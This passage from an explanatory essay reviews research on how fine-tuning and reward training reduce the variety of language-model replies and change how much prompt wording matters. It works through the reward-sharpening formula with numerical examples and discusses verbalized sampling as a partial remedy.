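Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's early loss of variety to its two teacher models. This is plausible, but comparing Think with the Instruct line doesn't isolate the teachers' effect, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct therefore regained some variety that Think had already lost. RL-Zero kept its variety, but its versions solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school word problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for the finished Think model.

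Some of the lost variety was in incorrect replies. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct replies, 57 to 64 per cent of the drop in variety remained on mathematics tasks, but less than 10 per cent remained on one set of programming problems.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the loss of variety. They started each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning trace, so that the model had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 per cent on the word problems and 32 per cent on geometry, but variety did not recover. They conclude that the loss comes from what the model has learned, not from the format of its output.

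That conclusion applies only to answers. The researchers removed the reasoning traces before measuring anything, so the 62 per cent figure doesn't show whether the Think models reason in the same way each time. A model could reach sixteen similar answers through different reasoning each time. The study also measures the spread among replies to the same prompt, so a model that had lost 62 per cent of its spread could still respond strongly to a change of instruction.

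### How training sharpens a preference

The standard theory of reward training shows how spread and shift can come apart. Each reply y to a prompt x earns a reward r(x, y), and the model pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before this stage. If training found the best possible compromise, the result would be

p_tuned(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

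where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the reward dominate. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1.

For two answers, A and B, the formula becomes a statement about odds:

tuned odds = reference odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

The rewards typically come from people who compare pairs of replies. In the standard model of such comparisons, r_A − r_B is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. Training then multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80 per cent of raters prefer one reply, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either reply and β is 0.1, the tuned model's odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, so it produces the preferred reply 99.9999 per cent of the time.

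Sharpening of this kind can enlarge a difference between two prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the preference for A is 60 per cent under a human-like prompt and 40 per cent under an exactness prompt. Raising the odds to the fifth power (β = 0.2) gives 1.5⁵ = 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent, for the human-like prompt and 12 per cent for the exactness prompt. The model becomes more repetitive, as the spread falls from 0.97 bits to 0.52, and more sensitive to wording, as the shift grows from 0.03 to 0.48.

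Sharpening can also erase a difference. Suppose the preferences for A are 60 and 55 per cent. The fifth power widens the gap, giving 88 and 73 per cent, but the twentieth power (β = 0.05, inside the usual range) gives 99.97 and 98.2 per cent. Someone who sampled each prompt 20 times would then see only A in about seven cases out of ten. Even preferences of 90 and 60 per cent would both rise above 99.9. With enough sharpening, the wording makes a visible difference only if it moves the preference across 50 per cent.

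The odds always move further apart, even when both answers look certain. In the second-to-last pair, the odds under the human-like prompt were 1.2 times those under the other prompt at the start and 60 times at the end. This may be why an instruction could multiply the probability of some opening words in a reasoning trace while nearly every trace still began with "Okay".

Real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, and real replies are much longer than A or B, so the numbers only illustrate what can happen. The formula still gives a reason to expect wording to matter, because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the reply. Developers reward models for doing what a prompt asks, so the same training that makes replies to one prompt more alike can make replies to different prompts less alike.

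### Who or what is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty, because a single number, β, controls both how close the model stays to its reference and how much variety it keeps. They propose setting the two separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours whichever reply scores best, and treats the penalty as a limit on the collapse. Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, since in the formula a reward gap sharpens the distribution of replies and β determines how much.

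*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option the reference model allows keeps some probability. But that probability could be 0.0001 per cent, which is too small for users to notice.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so a typical reply may earn a higher rating than an unusual one of the same quality. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The reply that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. If the reward contains a bonus for typicality with weight α, the formula becomes

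p_tuned(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

where r_true is the reward for actual quality. Among equally good replies, training then raises the reference model's own probabilities to a power greater than one. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With a β of 0.1, the first figure would give an exponent of 6.7, though it comes from one rating scale and from average probabilities per token, so it may not carry over to other training.

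This explanation fits the tie in the 500-dollar choice, where a small preference for the more familiar advice could decide the answer nearly every time.

None of these theories directly explains Olmo 3's largest loss of variety, which came during supervised fine-tuning, before that model had received any reward. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so if the examples resemble each other, the replies will too. The two teachers had already been through reward training, however, so some of the narrowness may come indirectly from that. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise finds that fine-tuning and reward training affect variety in different ways.

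The narrowing can also spread beyond the questions that caused it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that concentrated on one answer to problems they had solved also tried fewer different answers to problems they hadn't. Similarly, a habit rewarded on textbook gambles could appear on questions where it was never rewarded.

### When the instruction stops working

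Post-training doesn't always preserve the shift. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues had two versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model summarise Reddit posts. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of people's preferences provides the rewards. For each of 500 posts, the researchers compared 16 summaries with one another. They then compared single summaries of different posts.

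RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, both in wording and in meaning. It also slightly reduced the variety among summaries of different posts, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence that such a model tends to write in one style whatever the input. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference. Their first tests on general instructions also showed none, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

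The across-post figure corresponds to total variety, H(Y), and the same-post figure to the spread, H(Y | X). If these were entropies and the spread fell a lot while the total fell a little, the shift would have grown. Diversity scores don't add up as entropies do, so this is only suggestive. The result is a warning about style, but it doesn't show that the model had become less responsive to the posts.

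An experiment by Kirk and colleagues also conflicts with the simple theory. When they increased the penalty, the tuned model's answers to each prompt became less varied, even though a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied predecessor.

In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) used prompts closer to the instructions discussed here, asking three OpenAI models to write stories as authors who differed in education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. An analysis of recurring topics in the 4,374 stories found that the newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated itself far more than its two predecessors. Characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing, and the stories barely seemed to change with the requested author.

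This agrees with GPT-3.5's behaviour in the number game, where having a role affected its responses, but the choice of role hardly did. However, each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the design can't separate spread from shift. Hamilton also judged the effect of the author from the topics and by reading stories, but didn't estimate its size. A named identity may also give little information about how to tell a story. *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions that some tuned models refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme, even though that request is very clear.

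Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately produced such a failure. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that express different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one of the two values. At intervals, they tested the models with a neutral prompt and with prompts that described one of the values and told the model to answer according to it.

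With the neutral prompt, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. At first they readily followed instructions for either side, but as training continued they followed the opposing instruction less and less. The effect also appeared with reward training and was stronger when the penalty was weaker. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too.

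Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow default from a loss of response to instructions. Ordinary use reveals only the default. They deliberately made their training one-sided, which makes the cause easier to identify but gives little evidence of how far a commercial model has changed in the same way.

They also asked why the instructions stopped working. When a model didn't follow the requested value, it usually also failed to identify which answer matched that value when asked directly. In only a small share of the failures, the model could identify the matching answer but didn't give it. The researchers then trained the final Llama models only to match answers to values. After a few updates, both matching and following instructions rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the default mostly stayed the same. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording,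 so the training may also have taught the models to follow instructions directly.

### Asking for a spread of answers

Verbalized sampling is based on the idea that if different prompts lead a model to different typical replies, some prompt might have a varied reply as its typical one. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues write that "different prompts collapse to different modes", and the most typical response to this prompt is a distribution of jokes rather than a single joke.

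Verbalized sampling raised semantic diversity across poems, stories and jokes to 1.6–2.1 times its level under a direct request. The researchers also measured diversity at different stages of training Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they asked for one poem at a time, the diversity score fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent through the later stages.

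So the right prompt could still recover much of the missing variety. Karouzos and colleagues state that prompting or sampling alone cannot fix the problem, but the change they tested there was removing the reasoning, and they never asked the model for a set of answers. Still, the evidence on prompting is mixed. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* examined book reviews and computer code and found that simple changes to the prompt or sampling settings weren't enough to fix the problem.

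The probabilities may not be the important part either. Zhang and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 4, how different the outputs in each pair were. Jokes scored 1.83 with a direct request, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave 92.8 per cent of the answers to easy questions within 100 attempts when simply asked to list them all, and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B gave 92.4 and 89.3 per cent.

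In one test of human-like behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used recorded conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to Save the Children, and had models play the possible donor. Under direct prompting, the donations didn't vary as people's do. With verbalized sampling, the model proposed several replies at each turn and the software picked one. This brought the donations closer to the human distribution, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real donors' replies. The models' language was still more complicated than people's.

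The software's random pick produced part of that variety, so the model itself may not have become less predictable. That distinction hardly matters to someone who wants the range of human answers to the 500-dollar choice. Instead of writing "answer as a human would," which doesn't request a range, they could at least request one by asking for the answers that different people would give, with a percentage for each.

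### What the instruction might be doing

Sharpening explains how a small push can flip an answer, but not where the push comes from. An instruction to answer like a human may turn the problem into predicting what people would pick. This fits the finding that five of nine models chose more cautiously for a person than for themselves, and the DeepSeek-R1 trace that included what proposers tend to offer in real experiments.

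If the model is forecasting, the instruction should work best where the model knows what people do. That fits the number game, where calling GPT-4 human changed nothing but giving it the article on the original experiment brought its answers much closer to people's. (It may also have copied what it read.)

Another explanation is that the instruction selects a role, a set of words and behaviors that tend to occur together in the training text. The selfishness profiles in the money games support this, since they changed both the models' offers and the words used to justify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also supports it, because when playing a student volunteer it worked through the potions more diligently than real participants did. If it had been predicting their behavior, it should have been less diligent. The weak effect of the requested authors on gpt-3.5-turbo counts against this explanation, at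 least for that model. The model in Dierking and colleagues' study may have lost the link between the role and the answer that goes with it, which would be one way for a role to fail.

When a role matches what people really do, it is hard to tell whether a model is playing the role or forecasting people's behavior. The ultimatum game with the Indian instructions is more useful, because repeating the request to be human pushed several models' offers well above those of the participants there. Such high offers look more like role-playing than forecasting, although a bad forecast would look the same.

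The instruction might also affect the answer directly without showing in the reasoning, as the wrong suggestion did in GPT-4's addition test. DeepSeek-R1 hardly reacted to such suggestions, so this direct effect may matter less in models that depend on long reasoning. However, the comparison involves few models, and suggesting a wrong answer differs from asking for an exact one.

Finally, the texts may look alike because people compare the wrong part of them. Mutual information adds up along a text. If Y₁ is the opening and Y₂ is what follows, then

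I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

When every trace opens with "Okay", the first term is zero, and the instruction's whole effect must come later in the trace. If a request for exactness raises the share of traces that compute an expected value in the next sentence from 40 to 80 per cent, that sentence gives 0.12 bits of information about the prompt, already four times the shift in the example with preferences of 60 and 40 per cent.

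Similar text can also contain different answers. On questions about contested values, the finished Think model in the Olmo 3 study had lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity, so its replies to the same question had similar embeddings. Yet a program that checks pairs of sentences for logical conflict found more contradiction than agreement among them. Karouzos and colleagues can't say whether the model was expressing several points of view or was incoherent. A measure of overall similarity may score "take the sure 500" and "don't take the sure 500" as nearly the same advice, because they differ by one word.
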